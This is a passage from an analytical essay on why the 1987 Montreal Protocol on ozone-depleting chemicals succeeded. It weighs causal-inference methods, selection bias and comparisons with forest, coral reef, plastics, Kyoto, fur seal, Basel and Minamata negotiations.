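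Grundmann derived the network explanation from the ozone case, so that case can't also test it. The claim that one network won over the other's allies also comes close to restating that the supporters of controls prevailed. Testing the explanation would require measuring each side's strength before the outcome, perhaps by counting the companies, ministries and newspapers that backed controls in 1985.

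### When one cause produces another

Grundmann writes that DuPont's change of direction set off a chain reaction among producers. Some of the real factors therefore depended on others, which the five-factor model leaves out by treating each factor as separate.

DuPont pledged in a full-page newspaper advertisement in June 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, argues that this promise later bound the company, and that the ozone hole was the evidence that convinced it. DuPont's own statement of September 1986 did not mention the hole, so the hole's influence is uncertain. Suppose Grundmann is right and the true rule is "any four factors suffice". Removing the hole and holding everything else fixed leaves four of the five factors, so there is still a treaty. But without the hole DuPont would not have changed sides, which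 leaves three factors and no treaty. The hole was then necessary, even though the rule requires no particular factor.

Substitutes raise the same difficulty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* credits technology in its headline but also describes a "virtuous circle", starting long before the treaty was signed, in which advances in alternatives made policy easier. If technology and policy each advanced the other, anyone asking what would have happened without the technology must also decide how much of the policy to remove.

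### Scoring many attributes at once

Epstein and colleagues scored many causes at once to avoid choosing between them. They used the social-ecological system framework, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed from research on how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and pastures. It divides a case into the resource or pollutant, the groups that use or produce it, the rules that govern them, and the interactions among all of these. Each part has attributes that theory links to success or failure.

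| Attribute | How Epstein and colleagues scored it | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of ozone and the chemicals | High mobility | Harder to agree, because those who cut cannot keep the benefits |
| Boundaries of the chemicals' spread | Unclear | Harder to agree |
| Time the chemicals stay in the air | Usually long, from 2 to 550 years | Harder to agree, because negotiators may not live to see the benefits |
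| States | Many, with very different interests | Harder to agree |
| Producers | A few major ones, with similar interests | Easier for industry to organise against controls |

By these measures the treaty should have struggled. Its main advantage was that scientists could rate every substance on a single scale, its ozone-depletion potential, so negotiators could deal with the most damaging chemicals first.

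Epstein and colleagues conclude that success may have come from interactions between many attributes, where the effect of one depends on the state of another. Unclear boundaries usually discourage people from protecting a shared resource, but here the global reach of the damage seems to have motivated governments by creating a sense of crisis. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people care more about losses than about equal gains. The small number of producers helped companies to organise against controls, but it also made a worldwide problem more manageable.

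The toy model has 7,581 possible rules for five factors if adding a factor never hurts. If a factor can help in one combination and hurt in another, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules, and one success eliminates half of them.

The evidence for interactions is therefore thin. Epstein and colleagues warn against generalising from one case. They also admit that their scores average over important differences, such as when they rate a whole group's political power on a three-point scale, and that their database has no entry for media attention or a sense of crisis. For detailed questions about one case, they recommend other methods, such as process tracing. In a 2013 conference draft, they counted 26 potentially relevant variables. If each were simply present or absent, there would be about 67 million combinations.

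Epstein and colleagues' comparison of the years before and after 1989 doesn't help much either. In the toy model, the equivalent is a failure with none of the five factors and a success with all of them. Adding that failure excludes just one more rule, the one under which treaties always succeed. An interaction between two factors would show up only in cases where one was present without the other. The researchers hope to score many more pollution problems in the same way, which could supply such cases.

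### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One remedy is to look for minimal sufficient sets, which are combinations of factors that are enough for the outcome and include no unnecessary ones. There are ten such sets if any three of the five factors suffice, but only one if all five are required. In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding these sets. The researcher lists the combinations that occurred with their outcomes, then drops the factors that made no difference. Five factors have 32 possible combinations, and the ozone treaty is a case of only one.

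Some additional cases would help far more than others. Each of the lower rows in this table adds one case to the 1987 success.

| Evidence | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| The 1987 success alone | 7,580 |
| Plus a failure with no factors present | 7,579 |
| Plus a success with one named factor missing | 7,413 |
| Plus a failure with only two named factors present | 5,572 |
| Plus a failure with one named factor missing | 167 |

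The most useful case is a failure that lacked only one factor, because it shows that the factor was necessary. Such cases are hard to find, since failed negotiations usually lack several factors.

The ozone talks include a case similar to the 5,572 row. In March 1985 a few companies already made most of the world's CFCs, and the United States already favoured an international ban on CFC spray cans. Nobody had yet reported the ozone hole, published the single assessment or won over DuPont, and governments meeting in Vienna agreed only on a convention without controls. If that counts as a failure, it rules out "any one suffices" and "any two suffice", but not the other three rules in the first table. However, the governments also asked UNEP to call a conference on controls, so it may be fairer to call the outcome a postponement. The same governments agreed to controls two years later, so anything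 else that changed in between might explain the difference.

Another remedy is to ask which factors were in place first. If any three were enough, the report of the ozone hole completed a sufficient set in May 1985, and the assessment and DuPont's support weren't needed. If all five were required, DuPont's support completed the set in September 1986, a year before the signing. People tend to call the last factor the trigger and give it most of the credit, but it was no more necessary than the others if all five were required, and it was unnecessary if any three were enough. The order alone can't show which rule is right, because a treaty takes a long time to negotiate even when every condition is favourable.

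Grundmann notes that in February 1987, when all five factors were present, Lang said that no more than a 10 to 20% cut in CFCs was feasible in the next decade. As chairman of the talks, Lang might have been expected to notice if the causes were far more than enough for a halving. His remark therefore suggests that they were not, but the evidence is weak because he may have been lowering expectations on purpose.

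### The NESS test

Lawyers have a test designed for cases like the two fires. The legal scholar Richard Wright named it in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions that were actually present. The railway's fire and the dry timber in its path were a sufficient set without the other fire. Without the railway's fire, that set would not have burned the timber, so the railway's fire was a cause. The same reasoning makes the other fire a cause too. The test is close to Mackie's idea of an INUS condition, but it applies to what was present on one occasion.

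If any three of the five factors were enough, then the ozone hole, American pressure and DuPont's support were enough together. Without DuPont's support, only two of these remain, which is too few, so DuPont's support passes the test. The other four factors pass for the same reason. The CFC rule that the EPA issued in August 1988 fails because it did not exist when governments signed the treaty, although the expectation of a rule could still pass.

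This matches the ordinary sense that the factors caused the success together. But applying the test requires knowing which sets of factors were sufficient, and that is what is in dispute. The test is also easy to pass. DuPont's support passes under 7,413 of the 7,580 rules that fit the ozone success, and fails only under the 167 in which it makes no difference.

The test also doesn't measure how much the outcome depended on each factor. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that does. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other factors that would have to be removed before the factor in question became decisive. A factor scores 1 under "all five are required", one half under "any four suffice" and one third under "any three suffice". All five factors get the same score under each of these rules, so the measure can't rank them.

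### Is "everything mattered" an empty answer?

A critic could object that if every factor counts as a cause, the explanation is just a list of everything that was going on in 1987. The objection is fair if there is no rule for what belongs on the list. Someone who says only that science, public alarm, industry and American pressure all mattered would have said the same if the talks had failed, and then added what was missing.

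Adding a rule makes the answer informative. If any three of the five causes suffice, a treaty can succeed without a shared assessment or without the largest producer's support. If all five are required, a treaty will fail when either is missing. Negotiators who face a hostile dominant producer should therefore carry on under the first rule, but under the second they should win over the producer before doing anything else.

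The Multilateral Fund, graduated sanctions and compulsory licensing were all absent in 1987, so none of them can have been part of a sufficient cause of the signing. Anyone who claims that a combination of factors produced the treaty should be able to name the smallest combination that would have been enough, and at least one commonly cited factor that it excludes.

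## Allowing for having chosen a success

Most people who draw lessons from the ozone treaty chose it because it worked. Choosing cases by their outcome is called selection on the dependent variable, which is the variable the researcher wants to explain. Banerjee (2025), in *Montreal Protocol*, a column for the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, draws three lessons from the ozone treaty for a proposed treaty to phase out fossil fuels: raise public awareness, set up a fund and let countries move at different speeds. Banerjee admits that fossil fuels are the harder problem, but the column does not examine any case in which campaigners raised awareness, or governments offered money, and no treaty followed.

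### Fast-growing countries and weak unions

The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the best-known warning against this practice in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She imagines a researcher who wants to know why countries A and B grew faster than countries C to G but studies only A and B. The researcher can find out which features A and B share, but not whether C to G have them too. A feature that all seven countries share cannot explain why A and B grew faster.

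Geddes's main example is the theory that government control of organised labour helps economic growth. Many scholars had drawn this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments controlled or repressed unions. Geddes used US State Department reports on human rights to score developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly under government control, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

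| Countries compared | Variation in growth that repression accounts for | Apparent lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Seven East Asian countries | 56% | Repression helps growth |
| Developing countries generally | 7%, with slightly slower growth where repression was worse | Repression does not help |
| Only those at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% | Repression does not help |

The East Asian result is misleading because the region grew an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries by region came close to choosing them by growth. A comparison restricted to treaties in force is similarly flawed because it leaves out every negotiation that collapsed. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test that allowed for other influences on growth might still find an effect.

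The year a study ends can bias it in the same way. In the early 1960s, the economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's experience that inflation subsides once rival groups learn that nobody wins by pushing up wages and prices. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and Geddes points out that later figures show no sign of such learning. An account of the ozone layer that ended with the small hole of 2025 would also be more favorable than one that included 2026.

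### What Dion accepts and rejects

Dion replies that Geddes tested a different claim from the one many of these scholars made. Several of them wrote that control of labour was a prerequisite for growth, or that it had been historically necessary. The slow-growing countries with repressed unions that Geddes added do not test that claim. Only a fast-growing country with free unions could refute it, and the place to look for one is among the fast growers.

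The disagreement is clearest over Geddes's test of Skocpol's theory of revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries whose villages and landowners resembled those in the theory and checked whether defeat in war, her stand-in for a serious foreign threat, led to a social revolution within twenty years.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Bolivia, 1952 | Seven cases |
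| No defeat in the previous twenty years | Mexico, 1910, and Nicaragua, 1979 | All other cases |

The seven defeats without a revolution count against the claim that foreign threats are sufficient for revolution, but not against the claim that threats are necessary, which only Mexico and Nicaragua contradict. Geddes accepts that a looser definition of "threat" might include those two countries, but expects that it would also add dozens of threatened countries that had no revolution, which would further weaken the claim of sufficiency. Dion answers that the looser definition removes both counterexamples to necessity, and that the added countries are irrelevant to that claim.

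The dozens of threatened countries that had no revolution still weaken the support for the claim, because a threat that common would precede most revolutions even if it did not help cause them. The support for linking labour repression to fast growth is weakened in the same way, since Geddes found repression to be as common in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones.

To test whether the ozone treaty needed an industry with few producers, a researcher should therefore check whether other successful treaties had one too. Testing whether few producers are sufficient requires a list of every problem that involves few producers, including those on which talks collapsed or never began. Few people make such a list, partly because it is so much work. Gisselquist reports in *Paired comparison and theory development considerations for case selection* that political scientists often find the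 advice on choosing cases impossibly hard to follow, and commonly admit that they chose theirs for practical reasons. The ozone treaty is convenient to study because there are memoirs, court files and long series of measurements to draw on.

### What a chosen success is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the way of choosing a case matters. Suppose half of all attempts to make a treaty have some factor, such as an offer of payments, and 20% of the attempts without it succeed. If the factor is sufficient for success, every attempt with it succeeds. If it is not, suppose 50% do. Before looking at any case, the researcher thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

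In the first case, the researcher picks an attempt because it had the factor, and then finds that it succeeded. The chance of success is 1 if the factor is sufficient and 0.5 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises the probability of sufficiency from 0.50 to 0.67.

Suppose instead that the researcher picks an attempt because it succeeded, and then finds that it had the factor. Of 100 attempts, 50 have the factor, and 10 of the other 50 succeed. If the factor is sufficient, all 50 attempts with it succeed, so 50 of the 60 successes (83%) have it. If it is not sufficient and only 25 of those attempts succeed, 25 of the 35 successes (71%) have it. The likelihood ratio is 0.83/0.71, or about 1.17, so the probability that the factor is sufficient rises only from 0.5 to 0.54.

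| Why the researcher picked the case | What the researcher then found | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the factor is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had the factor | It succeeded | 2 | 0.67 |
| It had the factor | It failed | 0 | 0 |
| It succeeded | It had the factor | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| It succeeded | It lacked the factor | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| It had the factor and succeeded | Nothing new | 1 | 0.50 |

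Reaching a probability of 0.95 takes five successes in a row if the researcher chose the cases because they had the factor, and twenty if the researcher chose them because they succeeded. The last row covers someone who wants trade penalties in a new treaty and looks for a successful treaty that had them. The ozone treaty is bound to fit, so the fact that it fits is not evidence.

The ratio of 1.17 depends on how common the factor is. It rises to 1.64 if only a tenth of attempts have the factor and falls to 1.02 if nine-tenths do. Choosing the ozone treaty for its success therefore weakens the evidence less when the factor is rare, such as a dominant producer that publicly supports limits, than when it is as common as public concern.

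For necessity, a case picked for its success is instead the better evidence. If the factor is necessary, every success has it, compared with 71% if it is not, so such a case has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. A case picked because it had the factor has a ratio of 1, since half of such attempts succeed either way. The ozone treaty is slightly better evidence for "without payments, treaties fail" than for "with payments, treaties succeed", but people who cite it to support a new fund usually need the second claim.

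### Whether ozone was an easy problem

In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein suggested choosing cases by how hard they are for a theory. A most-likely case is one where the theory ought to hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there is very damaging. A least-likely case is one where the theory would be least expected to hold, so a success there is impressive. Eckstein's example of a least-likely case was Robert Michels's study of oligarchy, the concentration of power in a few hands. Michels found oligarchy even in socialist parties, whose members believed in democracy.

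How much a treaty's success shows about whether trade penalties help depends on how likely it was to succeed without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of treaties on a hard problem succeed without penalties, and that 40% would succeed with them if penalties help. One treaty that had penalties and succeeded then raises the probability that they help from 0.50 to 0.80. On an easy problem, where the rates might be 85% and 95%, the same success raises it to only 0.53. A failure on the easy problem would be more informative, lowering it to 0.25.

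Several writers on the ozone treaty think the problem was easy. Sunstein relies on the American estimates, in which the benefits far exceeded the costs. Barrett's theory treats modest first cuts as something countries would make alone, and Paterson says that nobody minded changing hairspray. On the other side, Parson argues that regulation was hard-won and that the substitutes came only because of it. Epstein and colleagues found that most of the attributes they scored should have made agreement harder. In February 1987 Lang, who chaired the talks, thought a 20% cut would be the most that governments could manage.

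Some of this disagreement comes from hindsight. People who remember how cheaply companies replaced CFCs tend to forget that in 1987 DuPont expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much. Sunstein's argument avoids this weakness because it relies on estimates American officials made before the Senate approved the treaty. But those estimates cover only the United States. The problem may still have been hard for the European Community, which sold CFCs abroad and for years opposed strict limits, or for poorer countries that were just starting to buy refrigerators. It was probably fairly easy to get Washington to agree and harder to get everyone else to.

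"Easy" also partly describes the success factors themselves. A problem is easy when few companies cause it, cheap substitutes exist and the benefits of solving it are large, so saying that the treaty worked because ozone was easy credits those circumstances. Whether ozone was easy matters much more for judging the features that negotiators designed, such as trade measures, the fund and the rules for tightening controls. If the circumstances would have produced a successful treaty under almost any rules, the success is little evidence for the particular rules that governments chose.

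Extreme cases also carry a risk that *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, calls "complexification". A researcher who knows an extreme case intimately can build an elaborate explanation out of details that matter nowhere else. The ozone treaty, with its universal membership, is about as extreme as a treaty can be, and accounts of it do include long lists of diplomats, lawsuits and laboratory results.

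### Forests and coral reefs

The missing cases are the problems that never got an effective treaty. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls these non-regimes, because his field uses "regime" for the rules and institutions that govern an issue. In *Science and International Environmental Policy* (2006) he compared ozone with deforestation and the decline of coral reefs. In 2007 he, Detlef Sprinz (the co-author of the effectiveness score), Gerald DiGiusto and Alexander Kelle published a research agenda on non-regimes, which argued that theories of why states cooperate came almost entirely from studying cases where they cooperated.

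Dimitrov's comparison also selects cases by their outcome, but it includes both successes and failures, which does far less harm. Epidemiologists often do the same when they compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. In the invented figures above, when the factor is not sufficient, 25 successes have it and 10 lack it, while 25 failures have it and 40 lack it. The odds of having the factor are four times as high among the successes. A researcher who studied every success but only one failure in five would still get four on average. A sample of successes alone cannot produce that figure. Dimitrov's design is the right one for estimating it, but he has too few cases to do so.

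Governments came close to negotiating a forest treaty. In 1990 the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies called for one. Malaysia and India led the opposition, arguing that forests belonged to the countries that contained them, and the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced only a non-binding statement of principles. Fifteen years of further talks ended in another non-binding text in 2007. Several factors from the ozone case were present, including public alarm about rainforests, American support and regular international surveys of forest loss. But forests are cleared by millions of farmers and loggers rather than a few companies, no substance could simply replace land, and rich countries did not agree to the special fund that poorer countries wanted.

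Efforts to protect coral reefs had fewer of the factors. Scientists agreed that reefs were dying in many places and knew several of the causes. In 1994 the United States and seven other governments founded a voluntary partnership, the International Coral Reef Initiative, but no major government pushed hard for a treaty. The causes ranged from fishing with dynamite to sewage and warmer seas, so there was no single industry to bargain with.

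Dimitrov concludes that scientists could describe how much forest and reef was being lost and why, but had much less reliable evidence that the losses harmed other countries. Governments therefore could not see what they would gain from limits abroad. For ozone, by contrast, the causes of the Antarctic hole were still in dispute in 1987, but it was clear that a thinner ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light no matter which country had released the gases.

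This is a claim of necessity, so two failures that lacked the factor are consistent with it but do little to establish it. Forests and reefs also lacked concentrated producers, so Dimitrov's comparison does not separate the two explanations. The ozone treaty could refute the claim if it succeeded without reliable knowledge of harm, and Banerjee writes that in the 1980s the evidence on how ultraviolet radiation affects people was inconclusive. That probably overstates the doubt, because doctors already linked sunlight to skin cancer. The open questions were about the size of the effect and the harm to eyes, immune systems and crops. Still, on a strict reading of "reliable knowledge", the ozone treaty would count as a success without it.

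A researcher who adds more non-regimes must decide which to count. Governments have made no treaty on a great many subjects, and on most of them nobody ever proposed one. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz suggested in 2004 that a failure is worth studying only if the outcome was possible. Forests meet this test, since governments negotiated over them for years. It is less clear that reefs do. Counting every neglected problem can make almost any factor look important, because neglected problems lack nearly all the factors that might explain a treaty.

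### The plastics talks

Plastic pollution is a better test, because negotiators had the Montreal Protocol in mind. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN members, asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2024 covering the whole life of plastic, including its production. *Plastikabkommen* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that production rose from 234 million tonnes in 2000 to 460 million in 2019, and that only 9% of the waste was recycled.

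Early drafts of the plastics treaty offered governments options like those in the ozone treaty, including limits on new plastic production, lists of chemicals and products to phase out, restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside, and a dedicated fund. Talks ended without an agreed text in Busan, South Korea, in December 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) lists production, chemicals, financing and implementation among the issues that still divided countries after Geneva. The chair resigned, and governments dealt with the vacancy at a one-day session in February 2026, which EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* describes as purely organisational. The Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano has led the talks since.

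The main dispute is over production. A coalition led by Norway and Rwanda wants to reduce it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other oil and gas producers want a treaty about waste and recycling. Jendrischik reports that some delegations in Geneva thought even mentioning production in the text went beyond what governments had asked for in 2022.

| Ozone factor | Forests | Coral reefs | Plastics |
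|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | On the loss and its causes, less on harm abroad | On the loss, less on harm abroad | On the quantities, less on harm to health |
| Public alarm | Yes | Some | Yes |
| American pressure for limits | Support for a treaty around 1990 | Only for a voluntary partnership | No, opposition to production limits in 2025 |
| Few producers | No | No | Partly |
| Ready substitutes | For some products | No | For some uses |
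| Payments | Requested, no special fund agreed | Aid projects | A fund proposed but not agreed |
| Support from the largest producers | No | No single industry | No |

The entry for plastics producers is "partly" because a 2021 estimate by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, found that twenty companies made the raw plastic behind more than half of the world's single-use waste. That is far more concentrated than farming or fishing, though less so than CFCs. Concentration helped in 1987 because DuPont, the largest producer, could gain from a limit, since it expected to sell substitutes at a much higher price. Plastics producers have little reason to follow its example. An oil company that makes plastic would lose a customer for its oil and gas, and many of the replacements, such as paper or refillable bottles, would come from other firms.

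Plastics and forests are strong evidence against the lesson Banerjee puts first, that public awareness is enough. Millions of people worried about rainforests in 1990 and about plastic in the sea after 2017, but governments did not agree to limits in either case. Awareness may still be necessary, or part of a combination that is sufficient.

The talks are a much weaker test of trade measures and payments. Both take effect only once a treaty exists, so a failed negotiation can show at most that proposing them was not enough to get a treaty. For the same reason, successful treaties contain them partly because the talks succeeded. The ozone treaty, for example, has a rule on trade with outsiders because its talks got as far as adopting rules.

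The way governments decide may matter as much as any of the nine factors usually credited for the ozone treaty. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community could go ahead without most of the world. The plastics talks have proceeded by consensus, so the oil producers can block a limit on production that most governments want. Supporters of limits could leave the talks and make their own treaty, as some campaigners have urged, but it would leave out major producers, whereas the 1987 treaty included the major CFC producers.

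It is also too early to call the plastics talks a failure. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported in October that Cordano was optimistic after informal meetings in Bangkok, and formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. The content of any deal is still unsettled. In August a lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained in Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty* that the word "production" had been removed from Cordano's working text or put in brackets, which mark wording that countries have not agreed. Cordano replied that the content was for member states to decide.

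His next version went further. According to *A Gut Punch*, a press release of 2 December 2026 from the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, it says that the treaty does not apply to the production of raw plastic, though some of the words are still in brackets. It also includes a dedicated multilateral fund, again in brackets. Researchers cited by Packaging Insights found that an earlier draft would not even have required countries to report how much plastic they make, and without those figures nobody could enforce a later limit as the ozone treaty does.

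If governments adopt something like this in March, researchers who define success as a signed treaty will count plastics as a success, while those who define it as cuts in production will count it as a failure. The ozone talks were once at a similar stage. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention, and almost four years later, about as long as the plastics talks have now lasted, they had only the Vienna Convention, which contained no controls. A researcher who judged the ozone talks then would have counted them as a failure.

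## Comparing the ozone treaty with a few other treaties

Comparing a treaty that succeeded with one that failed is an old way to look for causes. Most such comparisons still follow two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, a researcher takes several cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they all share. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with a case that lacks it, where the two are alike in all other respects but one, and concludes that this difference is the cause or a necessary part of it.

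Mill doubted that either method would work in politics. To find out whether tariffs make a nation rich, he wrote, we would need two nations alike in everything except trade policy, and no such pair exists. He also saw that the method of agreement can mislead when different causes can produce the same effect.

### Montreal and Kyoto

People usually compare the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which required 38 developed countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Poorer countries had no targets. The United States signed but never ratified, Canada later withdrew, and world emissions kept rising.

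| Proposed factor | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | On serious ozone loss if emissions kept growing | On a discernible human influence on climate |
| Public alarm | High, and American shoppers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half | Lower, with little change in what people bought |
| American leadership | Asked for a 95% cut | Asked only to hold emissions steady |
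| Few producers | Yes | No |
| Ready substitutes | About five years away | Expensive for most uses |
| Costs and benefits for the United States | Benefits far higher | Costs higher, in prominent estimates |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Yes | No |
| Payments | A dedicated fund from 1990 | Credits for projects in poorer countries, and small funds |
| Rules that can be tightened | Adjustments bind everyone without ratification | New targets need ratification |

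The two treaties differ on eight of the nine rows, although they differ on payments only in degree. The method of difference works only when the cases differ in a single factor. Here the cause could be any of the eight factors or any of the 247 combinations of two or more of them.

Comparing the Montreal and Kyoto treaties is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain resisted limits on CFCs but led the call for limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Neither a lasting American dislike of environmental treaties nor a lasting European enthusiasm for them can therefore explain both results. The US Senate also changed its position. It voted 80–2 in 1987 to ask for deep cuts in CFCs, but 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that would harm the economy or that set no limits for poorer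 countries over the same period as for richer ones. Sunstein notes that the ozone treaty would not have met the second condition, because it gave poorer countries ten extra years.

### Sunstein's case for costs and benefits

Sunstein thinks the row on expected costs and benefits to the United States explains most of the others in the table. He argues that both results depended largely on American decisions, and that those decisions followed from what officials expected. For ozone, he uses EPA estimates in billions of 1985 dollars.

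| | No controls | The United States cuts alone | All countries follow the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected that more than five million Americans would die of it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their CFCs.

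On these figures, the United States would have gained $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had done anything. It had no reason to free ride, so Sunstein denies that ozone was a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does best by leaving the cuts to others, but all do badly if everyone does so. But cuts by other countries would have brought Americans a further $2.2 trillion at no extra cost, and American cuts alone would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100. The United States therefore had good reason both to act and to press everyone else to act. For Kyoto, Sunstein assumes that American cuts alone would have brought no significant benefit, and prominent estimates put the costs above the benefits even if every party complied.

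Sunstein also describes how the estimates affected the decision. In 1987 the EPA wanted strong controls and the White House budget office opposed them. A study by the Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded both industry's and the EPA's estimates of the cost of controls. According to Benedick, the study was a major break in the dispute. So this explanation has a documented mechanism, which few rival explanations have.

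The figures are less solid. The EPA analysis that Sunstein cites dates from 1988, after the signing, so only the Council's study could have shaped the American position in Montreal. The estimate of American benefits also runs to 2165 and assumes that half the ozone layer would have gone by 2100 without controls. A rough worldwide estimate, which Sunstein takes from a Canadian study, stops at 2060 and puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the American total. Sunstein reasonably answers that his argument depends only on what officials believed at the time. Even so, the favourable estimate probably only settled a debate that the NRDC's lawsuit had forced on the administration.

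Low costs are also partly a result of other factors in the table, such as the expected substitutes, and Dugoua traces much of the research on these substitutes to the treaty itself. Attributing the treaty's success to its costs and benefits therefore doesn't show which of the other factors made its costs so low relative to its benefits.

The estimates also cannot explain why other countries joined, and Sunstein accepts that some of them needed payments. He also expected many countries to miss their Kyoto targets because the treaty was a bad bargain for them. In 2016 Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that stayed fully in the treaty had met their targets for 2008–2012, nine of them with the help of credits. The economic collapse of eastern Europe after 1990 and the recession of 2008 made the targets easier to meet. Still, Sunstein's account explains who took part much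 better than who complied.

Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, objects that far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and that addressing climate change requires much deeper cuts. This supports the case against comparing the ozone and climate treaties to test what makes a treaty succeed, since the two problems differed before anyone wrote a treaty.

Houser and Libecap (2017), in *Public Choice Issues in International Collective Action*, offer a rival explanation of the same two treaties, based on uncertainty. In their model, each government reports the net benefit it expects from a treaty, and the treaty goes ahead if the total is positive. Countries that gain can pay those that lose. Politicians choose what to report by weighing the wishes of domestic groups, and each extra unit of environmental improvement is worth less to a group than the one before. For example,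 if a group values a cut of *x* percent at the square root of *x*, a guaranteed 50% cut is worth 7.1 to it, but an even chance of 0% or 100% is worth only 5, although the average cut is the same. Greater uncertainty about what a treaty will achieve therefore lowers support for it, and Houser and Libecap conclude that waiting for better information on climate was reasonable for politicians.

The argument depends on what people are uncertain about. If they are unsure how bad the damage will be without a treaty, caution can make them want the treaty more, as insurance. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan made this point about climate in another reply to Sunstein. Ozone fits this view fairly well, since official projections of ozone loss had varied widely and governments still signed. Comparing Montreal and Kyoto cannot show whether expected benefits or uncertainty mattered more, because nobody can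 hold either one constant across the two treaties.

### Three treaties that break the pattern

A better use of comparison is to look for treaties that have some of the nine factors without the others.

By 1911 the fur seal herds of the North Pacific were collapsing, mainly because ships were killing seals at sea, where many of the carcasses sank. The United States had banned its own citizens from hunting at sea in 1897, which left more seals for Canadian and Japanese crews. In the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) agreed to ban hunting at sea and to refuse imports of skins taken there. The United States and Russia, which owned most of the breeding islands, each promised 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. The main American herd grew from roughly 200,000 to more than a million by 1940. Japan left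 the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating its fish.

The Basel Convention of 1989 followed scandals over European companies dumping toxic waste in Africa. It requires an importing country's written consent to each shipment of hazardous waste and bans trade with countries outside the treaty, except under separate agreements with comparable standards. About 190 countries have joined. The United States signed it but never ratified it. In 2014 the economists Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson found almost no evidence in trade records that the treaty had reduced the waste trade.

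The Minamata Convention of 2013 ends many uses of mercury, including in batteries, thermometers and some lamps. Countries can still export mercury to non-members if the importer consents and gives certain assurances. Small-scale gold miners use mercury to separate gold from ore, and they release more than a third of the mercury that people put into the air. Under the treaty, governments need only reduce this use and, where feasible, end it.

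| Factor | Fur seals, 1911 | Basel, 1989 | Minamata, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public alarm | Some | Yes | Some |
| American leadership | Yes | No | Yes, from 2009 |
| Few producers | Four countries, many ships | No | No |
| Ready substitutes | No | Treatment at home, at a higher cost | For most products, but not for small-scale gold mining |
| Costs and benefits for the United States | Good with a treaty, poor if acting alone | Disputed | Good, since American law already met most of the duties |
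| Trade measures | Ban on skins taken at sea | Ban on trade with outsiders, with exceptions | Consent and certificates |
| Payments | Shares of the skins | Small voluntary fund | Grants from an existing international fund |
| Rules that can be tightened | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The herd recovered | Nearly all states joined, with little effect on trade | Fewer uses in products, but gold mining continues |

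The fur seal treaty is evidence against three conditions that have been called necessary. It worked without a substitute for seal skins, without a procedure for tightening the rules, and without a leading country that would gain from acting alone, since cuts by the United States alone had achieved nothing. The four governments could bargain face to face and divide the skins among themselves, so these conditions could still be necessary for treaties that need more than a hundred members. Limiting the argument to such treaties is fair, but it removes one of the few clear successes from the evidence.

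The Basel Convention is evidence against the claim that a ban on trade with outsiders is sufficient to change what companies do. The ban may have fallen short because it has exceptions, or because buyers and sellers of waste inside the treaty both want the trade to continue. Basel did achieve near-universal membership without American leadership or large payments, so neither is necessary for that outcome. But a treaty with few requirements is easier to join, so Basel is weaker evidence about membership of a demanding one.

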